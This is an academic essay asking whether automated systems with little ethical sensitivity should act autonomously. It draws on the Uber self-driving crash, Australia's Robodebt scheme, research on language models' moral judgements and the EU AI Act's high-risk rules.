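On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Chesterman describes her as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates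 transport accidents.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system tracked her from then on without ever classifying her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
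| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using its record of the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that the pedestrian was walking across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Uber's engineers had given it no way to anticipate from the start that a pedestrian might cross between crosswalks, so it could have predicted her crossing only by consistently classifying her as a pedestrian and tracking her movement.

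Uber's staff knew that pedestrians sometimes cross away from crosswalks, but nobody had built that knowledge into the software. The company's test cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way. Their training also covered the possibility.

Uber deliberately had the software suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, though the system didn't alert her. Afterwards the system would brake hard only if braking within a set limit could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late for that, so the system planned to slow down gradually.

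A human driver who can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as she can, because the person might survive a slower impact. Uber's rule didn't account for this. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system, because Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that the braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The safety driver was supposed to make up for all this by watching the road with her hands over the wheel and her foot above the brake. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding.

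The NTSB gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, so a person overseeing a machine may become less reliable as the machine improves.

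Autonomy contributed to Herzberg's death because the self-driving car made it easy for the one person who could have recognised the danger to stop watching. But design and company policy caused most of the failure. After the crash, Uber made several changes, none of which gave the car any ethical sensitivity. It changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object was reclassified and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It also phased out the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when that would only lessen the impact, and put a second operator back in each car.

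According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim about a crash its engineers had already studied. Even if it is correct, Uber added this exception only after someone had died because it was missing.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes how the scheme compared the income people reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

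The problem came from averaging yearly income over fortnights. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the rest. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Her tax return shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. The arithmetic is correct, but her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, which can't be worked out from a yearly total.

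In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on this averaging. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. The government elected in 2022 gave a higher number of victims, more than 500,000, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

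The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and said it had traumatised people on the off-chance that they owed money. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's finding that the system was extremely rigid, with business rules that allowed only a few defined actions. A caseworker could have noticed that a claimant had lost her job in January and asked for her payslips, but the program had no way to treat the date as a reason to doubt the debt.

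The argument about exceptions predicts this kind of failure, although the exceptions here were hardly rare, since anyone with irregular earnings could be one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme had met heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. According to the Senate committee report that barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces, much of the early criticism concerned the automated assessments and how the government told people about them. Most of the people who could recognise the mistake were claimants and critics outside the program, who had no power to stop it.

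The government later refunded debts or cut them to zero, and paid compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists about A$112 million in payments in 2022 and a further A$475 million under a settlement that the Federal Court approved in June 2026. But a refund can't reverse the harm people had already suffered. AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that some went into extreme debt, went without food or died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

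Much of this failure would have happened without a computer. The averaging rule and the decision to keep using it were matters of policy, and if ministers had ordered officials to average incomes by hand, the officials would have produced the same unlawful debts, though more slowly. The catchwords to Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* describe "ministerial incompetence" and a failure by ministers and public servants to find out that the scheme was unlawful.

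Autonomy made the policy's effects worse by letting the government send notices to hundreds of thousands of people without an official considering each file. It also removed a chance for somebody to object. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun's summary of the Commission's message, "There should have been a human in the loop", though Sun notes that Robodebt wasn't technically an AI system. A human reviewer would have helped only if the government had let her ask for payslips and drop the debt. An official whose job was to confirm the averages would have approved nearly all of them.

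The two cases also differ in what the machines could have detected. In Tempe, the classifications kept changing, which was a sign that something was wrong, and a rule to slow down when that happened might have saved Herzberg. Robodebt's figures gave no comparable sign because the program could compute every average without error, so better detection of its own uncertainty would not have protected the claimants.

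Robodebt might have faced a further objection even if every debt had been real. Chesterman argues that automated decisions about rights risk treating people purely as means, which calls the legitimacy of those decisions into question, especially when a public authority makes them. This objection concerns how governments may use their power.

### Defibrillators, autopilots and driverless taxis

Some machines do serious work without ethical sensitivity or step-by-step approval, and few people want to stop them. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and gives it an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. The device cannot judge what a life is worth, but it acts without anyone's approval because waiting for a doctor's permission could kill the patient.

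The defibrillator is acceptable largely because the decision depends on something the device can measure. A certain kind of heart rhythm almost always means the patient needs a shock, and at that moment delay is usually worse than an unnecessary shock. But a patient dying of cancer may not want her heart restarted, and the device can't detect that. She and her doctor can foresee the situation, though, and the doctor can switch off the shocks beforehand.

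Someone who can foresee an exception can sometimes intervene days or years before the moment of action. A defibrillator is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every high-impact system needs approval for each step, but it doesn't show that nobody has to recognise the exceptions.

Aircraft autopilots, which Chesterman notes have long controlled planes in limited circumstances such as cruising, are a weaker counterexample. An autopilot follows a course that people have chosen, through airspace that controllers try to keep clear, and trained pilots can take over. At cruising height, they usually have more time to do so than Uber's safety driver had. Pilots aren't a perfect safeguard, since the NTSB cites research that found complacency about automation in aviation crashes too. Much of the safety comes from how predictable the task is.

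Driverless taxis are the strongest counterexample to a strict rule against autonomy for high-impact systems with little ethical sensitivity. Companies such as Waymo carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, on city streets shared with children, cyclists and jaywalkers. Their designers can't rely on empty airspace or on a pilot who is ready to take over. If these cars are safer than human drivers, the rule looks hard to defend.

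Human drivers set a low standard for autonomous vehicles to meet. Chesterman notes that more than a million people die in traffic accidents each year, mostly through driver error, and that many observers expect autonomous vehicles to be far safer eventually. People may be better than cars at recognising that a frightened child is about to run into the road, but they also get tired, drink and look at their phones. If these ordinary mistakes kill more people than cars' failures to recognise unusual cases, insisting on human drivers will lead to more deaths.

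However, comparing crash rates per mile is fair only if the human drivers were using similar roads in similar conditions and both sides count the same kinds of crash. People don't report every scrape to the police, while a fleet's sensors may record them all. Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet must drive an enormous distance before researchers can estimate its death rate with much confidence. A company that publishes its own comparison also chooses the baseline, so outside researchers need enough of its data to check whether another reasonable baseline would change the result.

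Misselhorn points out that a car's technical settings might favour its passengers' safety and shift danger onto more vulnerable road users, without anyone stating this as a moral choice. A fleet of such cars could have fewer crashes overall but be more dangerous for pedestrians. Separate crash figures for pedestrians and cyclists would help detect this.

A good crash record would rebut the argument about exceptions in the case of driving, at least in the places where the company collected the record. It would show that the cars' grave mistakes were rare enough to be worth accepting in exchange for the ones they prevented. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that nobody may programme a car to choose its victims, but that objection concerns unavoidable collisions, not ordinary driving.

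The same kind of evidence is harder to gather for welfare systems. A collision is hard to miss, and people broadly agree on what counts as one. But a false debt looks like a real one until somebody checks it, and frightened or confused claimants may simply pay. Robodebt had been running for years by the time its record was clear. The case for withholding autonomy is therefore stronger where a system's mistakes are hard to count, even if each one does less harm than a crash.

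### Can limits, tests and certificates replace sensitivity?

The defibrillator suggests a general reply to the argument, which is that people can do the moral thinking in advance, give the machine a narrow job and test it thoroughly, so that it never needs to recognise an exception by itself. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the applicable regulations. A certificate could then replace approval of each step.

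Narrow limits are important to this reply. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a system's level of autonomy from its scope, the number of functions it performs by itself. The two can trade off. A vacuum cleaner that only has to cross a room and avoid furniture may need less human involvement than one that also decides when to clean. Engineers of driverless cars similarly specify an operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself. Designers and inspectors are more likely to think of the exceptions when they have fewer situations to consider.

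Lowering a system's impact may secure some of the benefit of autonomy, as it does when a factory fences off a robot. This is harder for a car travelling at 45 mph on a public road, because people want to travel quickly and pedestrians can step off the kerb.

Uber's car could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped beforehand, and at the time of the crash it was on an 11.2-mile loop. Uber restricted testing around Tempe to speeds of up to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The crash happened within all these limits, on a dry road with street lighting. Limits on place, speed and weather are easy to write down and check, but they didn't prevent the car from encountering a woman with a bicycle.

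Testing has a similar weakness. Uber had driven the same route about 50,000 times without fixing how its software handled people crossing between crosswalks. The operators had already encountered such people, so more miles might not have helped unless somebody noticed that these encounters mattered and changed the software.

Certification also depends on turning a norm into a requirement that inspectors can check. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet convert written standards into formal specifications for software tools to verify. They also found that most existing standards covered autonomy and uncertainty barely or not at all, though they think autonomy is both more necessary and more dangerous under uncertainty. A checkable requirement such as "brake within 0.2 seconds of classifying a pedestrian" would not have protected Herzberg, because the system never classified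 her as a pedestrian.

A system can also pass every test of whether it follows its rule when the rule is wrong. An inspector who checked only whether Robodebt calculated averages correctly might have approved it. Anyone certifying such a system would also have to ask whether averaging was lawful and how it would affect people with irregular incomes. The Royal Commission's recommendations partly address this. According to iTnews, the Commission wanted the government to make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. It also wanted people to have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, so that someone could catch exceptions the experts had missed.

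Finally, certification protects people only if an authority requires it. When Uber's car hit Herzberg, the federal government had no safety standards for automated driving systems. Companies could voluntarily send it a report on their safety practices, but it did not approve or reject these reports. Arizona required a written statement about safety only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber had an operator in the driver's seat, so it didn't have to submit one.

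## Would greater ethical sensitivity justify more autonomy?

Limits and certificates do not make a machine more ethically sensitive. Engineers could instead try to build one that recognises exceptions for itself. If the welfare program could detect that a claimant's records disagreed because she had lost her job in January, officials would have much less reason to check its decisions.

Philosophers mostly discuss this possibility in debates about artificial moral agents, which are machines that make moral judgements without a person's help at the time. They disagree about whether anyone could or should build such machines. Whether the machines would judge well matters most for autonomy, but many of the arguments are about other questions.

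### Should anyone build moral machines?

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines in detail six reasons that supporters have given for building these machines and rejects them all. Much of its argument is that a machine can work on matters of life and death without making moral decisions. For example, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether there is a risk of a heart attack, but the operator who sees the estimate decides what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog could hurt someone in a care home, but people train it to be safe and don't expect it to reason about ethics.

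To keep machines from hurting people, van Wynsberghe and Robbins think engineers should make them safer or restrict where people use them, just as we put guards on lawnmowers and keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They also object to calling a safe machine "moral", because the word can lead people to believe that the machine cares about them. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly can reason ethically.

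Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only has to be safe. But a robot that never pushes anyone into a river might still let a man drown. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to choose whose safety comes first, and a care robot that considered only safety would ignore a patient's right to refuse her pills. Formosa and Ryan conclude that some machines need moral judgement in situations like these, when leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

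The argument is strongest when nobody has time to step in, as in a road emergency. It is much weaker for a welfare payment, which can continue for another week while an official reads the file. It is also dangerous to accept inefficiency as a reason without further conditions, since the Australian government could have said that checking Robodebt's notices was inefficient.

A machine can also be a moral agent in Formosa and Ryan's sense without being very sensitive. They imagine a car that, when it can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They call its ethics simplistic but count it as a basic moral agent, and think engineers could probably build it today. But giving a machine an ethical principle doesn't help it detect the people the principle is meant to protect. The car's rule would not have helped Elaine Herzberg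 in Tempe, since Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian.

Part of the dispute is about what "artificial moral agent" means. Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019), replying to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, also use the term for machines designed to avoid unethical consequences. A robot that is merely safe may qualify under that definition.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a more serious point about trust. Supporters say that machines need moral judgement because nobody can predict what complex machines will do in new situations, but also that this judgement will make the public trust the machines. If nobody can predict the situations, it is hard to see how anyone could check the machine's judgement of them beforehand. Formosa and Ryan accept that a more autonomous machine may be less predictable, but reply that people can come to trust it by working with it and learning which principles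 it follows. That may be true of a care assistant that makes small mistakes while people get to know it, but it is a bad way to find out whether a program can be trusted to cut off someone's income.

People who hand over moral decisions may also get worse at making them. Formosa and Ryan take this risk seriously, especially in care work, but think it would be perverse to reject a better decision-maker just to keep practising. They suggest people could practise in virtual environments instead. The same risk applies to human review, since an official who hasn't decided a difficult case in years may be a poor judge of the ones the machine sends her.

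### Can a machine learn what matters?

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, observes that the main principles of ethics, such as being honest and not harming people unnecessarily, would fit on a short handout. Nobody becomes a good person by reading it. One explanation is that recognising what matters is a skill. A good nurse may notice that a patient who claims to be fine is frightened, without being able to explain how. If nobody can write down the rules for doing this, engineers can't program them.

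That is a good argument against handwritten rules, but engineers don't have to write the rules themselves. Formosa and Ryan point out that people also struggle to write down how to play the board game Go expertly, yet programs have become experts at it. A machine might similarly learn from many examples to recognise what matters.

However, a Go program can check whether it won, while moral dilemmas, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins note, don't end in a win or a loss. A machine has to learn from people's judgements instead, and people make mistakes and disagree. For example, the Andersons' early program MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on example cases. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one particular ethicist would say.

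Disagreement is less of a problem where a profession or a government has adopted public standards. Formosa and Ryan mention the rules of war and the principles of bioethics, which have broad though not universal support. They expect the first moral machines to be able to deal with moral problems in one domain but not another.

Welfare decisions might suit a specialist of this kind. An official should decide a claim by standards that a colleague would apply in the same way and that the claimant can look up, not by her own vision of the good life. This takes a narrower range of moral understanding than being a good friend or parent. But she still needs to be able to apply a standard to a particular case, for example by recognising a reasonable excuse for missing an appointment.

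### Could a machine judge well without being moral?

Sparrow makes the stronger claim that machines can't be moral at all. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam lets him die, his father's organs could save three people. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another decade with a lower quality of life. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

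Sparrow thinks Adam acted foolishly. Nobody would say the same of someone who used an app to calculate mortgage interest, because it doesn't matter who does a calculation. But Adam's decision is about his own father, and if he later feels remorse, it will be for what he did, whatever the app advised. Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person giving it. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow struggles to imagine a machine that could feel remorse.

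This plausibly explains what is wrong with Adam. He has treated his own decision as someone else's. But the app's advice may still have been right, and Adam might have done the same thing after a long talk with a wise friend. Sparrow himself accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. A claimant whose payments are at stake mostly needs the decision to be correct, and a machine could make a correct decision without being capable of remorse.

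Several other arguments about whether machines are moral agents also leave open how well they would judge. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) argues that a machine can't deserve praise if outside humans supply all its rules and the means of getting them. The article compares such a machine to a mousetrap, which can be very good at catching mice even though it deserves no praise. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* describes Beavers's distinction between an agent that does the right thing, "however determined", and a responsible moral agent. For its sensitivity to justify autonomy, a machine would need to do the right thing reliably, but it wouldn't need to be responsible. Somebody else would then have to be responsible, and Sparrow thinks that high enough stakes may be a strong reason not to use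 a machine at all.

The two questions aren't completely separate. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that a machine's behaviour may not show why it behaved that way, and that machines lack the experience needed to act for the right reasons. Even someone who doesn't care about a machine's inner life should care about what it responds to. Software that handles welfare claims might learn to spare anyone whose letter contains the word "hospital". It would get many cases right but miss a claimant who wrote only that she had been on Ward 7.

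*Moral zombies*, which denies that algorithms are moral agents, also suggests that engineers might never build an algorithm that behaves like a human moral agent in every respect. Experiments can at least show how close they have come.

### How well do language models judge?

Most recent experiments use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Some of the results look very good. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an experiment by Dillion and colleagues in which 900 people rated advice that GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave on 50 ethical dilemmas. Appiah writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and their ratings for nuance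 did not differ significantly.

People may rate moral advice highly because they like how it is written, so a high rating isn't proof of good judgement. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without telling them which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher, but *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the experiment, attributes this to GPT-4's style. The reply also notes that the human answers came from undergraduates, who are a weaker comparison than Appiah.

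*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* followed a 2023 pilot study by the same researchers, who tried to deal with style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They then compared its advice with his on 20 dilemmas from the column. Knowledge at Wharton lists the raters as 18 ethics experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. None of them knew who had written what. According to Penn Today, even experienced professionals couldn't say which advice was more useful, and randomly recruited participants preferred GPT-4's 59.6% of the time. This makes it harder to attribute the result to style alone, though the raters were still judging how useful the advice seemed. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urges caution about such findings because the column's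 questions are so difficult.

Other experiments test whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording changes. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the other dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing, even when acting might help more people.

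A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People didn't show this pattern. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, found both biases again.

These biases could do serious damage in a welfare office. Suppose one office asks a model whether to stop a woman's payments, and another asks whether to continue them. A model that tends to say "no" would keep her payments going in the first office and end them in the second, on the same facts. Omission bias protects claimants only when payments continue by default. If payments lapse unless the system renews them, a bias toward doing nothing, which might look like caution, can leave claimants without money.

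The researchers also looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot, which had extra training to behave like a good assistant, showed both biases strongly. The version without fine-tuning didn't, nor did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Training a model to behave better therefore doesn't necessarily make its moral judgements more consistent.

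Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to trivial changes, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't stand up, which weakens any praise or criticism of the models that relied on those findings.

Replacing a system's model can change its moral judgements too. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the same two dilemmas 1,000 times each. When the question was whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, 41.5% of GPT-4o's answers were yes and 30.7% were no, while 99.2% of o1-mini's were yes. When it was whether to push a man off a footbridge, none of GPT-4o's answers were yes, but 40.1% of o1-mini's were. Philosophers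 disagree about these dilemmas, so the figures don't show which model's judgement is better. But an agency that tested GPT-4o and then switched to o1-mini would be using a system with quite different moral tendencies from the one it tested.

Unequal treatment is more worrying in public services. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials, using dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, and found significant biases in all nine. These biases varied with the model and the dilemma, so an agency couldn't correct for them with a single adjustment.

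Some researchers measure judgement by how closely it matches public opinion. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared how text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o rated 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the situations, and the models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did. Models can achieve a high correlation by putting the situations in roughly the right order, but a program that decides when conduct is bad enough for a penalty also has to put the threshold in the right place. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the models judged well because, as Sparrow points out, the majority can be wrong.

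Companies have since replaced all the commercial models named in these experiments, so newer ones may have lost some of these biases or picked up others. Researchers are working on better measures. *OMIT the Action* (2026) aims to measure omission bias independently of how a question is framed. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites a roadmap for evaluating moral competence in language models, along with MoReBench, a test that focuses more on how a model reasons than on its answer. Examining the reasoning could help reveal a model that gets the right answer by luck, provided the reasons it writes down are the ones that produced the answer.

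### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

People who write to an advice column have already noticed a moral problem, picked out the facts that seem relevant, and asked a question about them. GPT-4o and Appiah only had to answer the question. MedEthEx had even less to detect, because the ethicist who trained it also specified how strongly each moral duty applied. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* reports 100 runs of the Moral Competence Test on ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0, both now superseded. That test also supplies the moral considerations, since respondents are given arguments for and against an action and rate how acceptable each one is.

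An unattended welfare system has to recognize ethical problems that no one has pointed out to it. Suppose a welfare office stops payments to anyone who misses three appointments without a good reason. If someone asks a language model whether it would be fair to stop payments to a woman who was in hospital at the time, it will very probably say no. But an unattended system would have only her file, which lists three missed appointments and, several pages later, a temporary address that is a hospital. Its instructions are to process missed appointments. It would have to notice the address, connect it with the dates and hold off on stopping her payments.

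The case would be harder still if the file didn't mention the hospital. The system would then have to recognise that it didn't know why she had missed the appointments, and that the reason mattered enough to phone her. Its ability to answer questions about hospital stays well wouldn't help if it never asked her for the reason.

A test of whether a system notices ethically relevant details should therefore give it an ordinary job without mentioning ethics. Testers could make two copies of a realistic file that differ only in the address, one with the hospital address and one with a friend's. A system that stopped payments only in the copy with the friend's address would probably have noticed the difference, while a lenient system would continue payments in both. A third copy, with an address on Hospital Road, could catch a system that reacts only to the word "hospital".

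Tests should score what the system does as well as what it writes. A system that mentions the hospital in its notes but still stops the payments fails the test.

They also need to count false alarms, because a system that sends every file to an official misses nothing but saves no work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 files contain a good excuse. A system that flags 18 of those 20, along with 49 of the other 980, sends the official 67 files and wrongly cuts off two people. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to those two people and on how many mistakes an official would make reading all 1,000 files. Testers should measure this by giving officials the same files, not assume that officials would be perfect, because Beck and colleagues found that human reviewers often miss errors of understanding.

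Exceptions nobody has thought of are the hardest to test for, since testers can only plant exceptions they already know about. It would help to use files from decisions that a tribunal later overturned, after the agency removes everything added since the original decision. Some of these files would contain exceptions that real officials missed. They should be unpublished, because a language model might have learned the outcome of a well-known case from its training text. Even then, the test would leave out people who were wrongly cut off and never appealed.

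Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, so the testers should repeat the test with differently worded instructions and run it again whenever the agency changes the model.

A system that did well could first be allowed to process ordinary files alone and send the exceptions to an official, which would require it to notice exceptions but not resolve them. Letting it resolve them too would require evidence that it also judges them well, which experiments with fully described cases could help provide. Evidence of either ability would apply mainly to the job the testers had chosen. A system that is good at spotting why people miss appointments might still fail to notice that a man is filling in his elderly father's forms and keeping the money.

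## Which decisions does the law let a system make alone?

Legislators couldn't wait for tests of this kind before deciding what software may do alone. The main laws in the European Union, Britain and the United States base their safeguards on how a system's decisions can affect people, and don't relax them for a system that judges well. They leave minor automated decisions largely unrestricted.

### The AI Act's risk tiers

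The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) entered into force in August 2024, though many of its rules start later. It bans a few practices. It allows high-risk systems but places many duties on their providers (the companies that develop them or put them on the market) and their deployers (the organisations that use them). For a few other kinds of system, it requires only transparency, such as marking synthetic images as AI-generated. The Act leaves nearly all other systems alone, including spam filters.

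A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. The annex covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Before the European Commission, the EU's executive, adds a use to the list, it must consider how serious the harm could be, how many people it could reach and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. These factors are close to the components of ethical impact.

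The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets welfare benefits. But the Act applies only to AI systems, which infer how to produce their outputs from the data they receive. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that not every automated decision-making system fits that definition. Robodebt averaged incomes by a fixed rule, so a European copy might fall outside the Act, even though it could do more damage than most systems on the list.

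Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the experiments on human review give little reason to think awareness alone prevents it.

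Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The strictest rule is for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A provider could argue that it's enough for a supervisor to watch the system and be able to stop it. On the Knight essay's scale, that supervisor is closer to an observer than an approver. The Act is therefore less strict than the proposal that a high-impact system with little ethical sensitivity needs approval for each step.

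### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some software with a listed purpose has hardly any influence on what happens to anyone. Article 6(3) allows its provider to treat it as not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions. The Commission's draft guidelines explain these conditions in detail but are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

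Condition (a) is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data, filing documents under fixed categories or finding duplicates. A program that sorts school applications by the year group each child is applying for would qualify. A program that scores or ranks documents, or labels them "useful" or "less useful", probably would not, because the person making the decision may pay less attention to some of them.

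Condition (b) covers software that improves the result of work a person has already finished. It might make a written decision clearer, flag a contradiction in it or link its conclusions to the evidence. It must not substantially change the decision, and the European Commission adds that its edits should not alter the legal or economic position of the people affected.

Under condition (c), software may look for patterns in decisions people have already made, or for departures from those patterns. For example, it might notice that a teacher has marked one class more harshly than usual. That finding can lead to a different mark, but only after a proper human review, which must also consider what the teacher took into account. The software is not allowed to work out its own marking criteria from the teacher's past marks and propose a new mark.

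Condition (d) covers preparation for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files. A program could show a benefits official the relevant law and her office's internal guidance. If it recommended what to do about a particular claim, it would no longer be preparing for the assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its purpose is on the list, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Customs software that assesses whether a shipment breaks import rules doesn't profile anyone. Software that checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies might meet condition (c), but it would lose the exemption if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics.

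Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system either. If it did, a company could make any system low-risk by hiring someone to sign off on its decisions. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that such involvement matters only where it helps to show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. The Commission's position fits Green's finding that people can't reliably provide the oversight that policies call for.

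The exemption covers fewer systems than the argument for letting low-impact systems act alone would, because it depends on how much the software influences a decision. The Commission's draft allows no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. The provider of a ranking tool therefore can't qualify for the exemption by showing that the tool's mistakes are rare and easily undone, or that it is unusually good at noticing exceptions.

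Influence can also understate a task's impact. Suppose a welfare office uses software to file incoming letters, and it puts a hospital's letter in the wrong claimant's file. The official never sees the letter and stops the patient's payments because the patient missed appointments. Few tasks are more procedural than filing, but here it decided the case. The Commission seems to recognise part of this problem, since it would exempt software that files visa documents only if the software doesn't filter out or hide any of them. That condition would not prevent accidental misfiling.

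### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027, and those that are high-risk because of product safety law have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus didn't change Article 14 or the four conditions in Article 6(3). As of October 2026, the Act's main safeguards for high-risk systems are law but don't yet apply.

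Some systems may never have to meet these duties. If a provider puts a system on the market before the duties begin, they apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could keep using an old recruitment program indefinitely.

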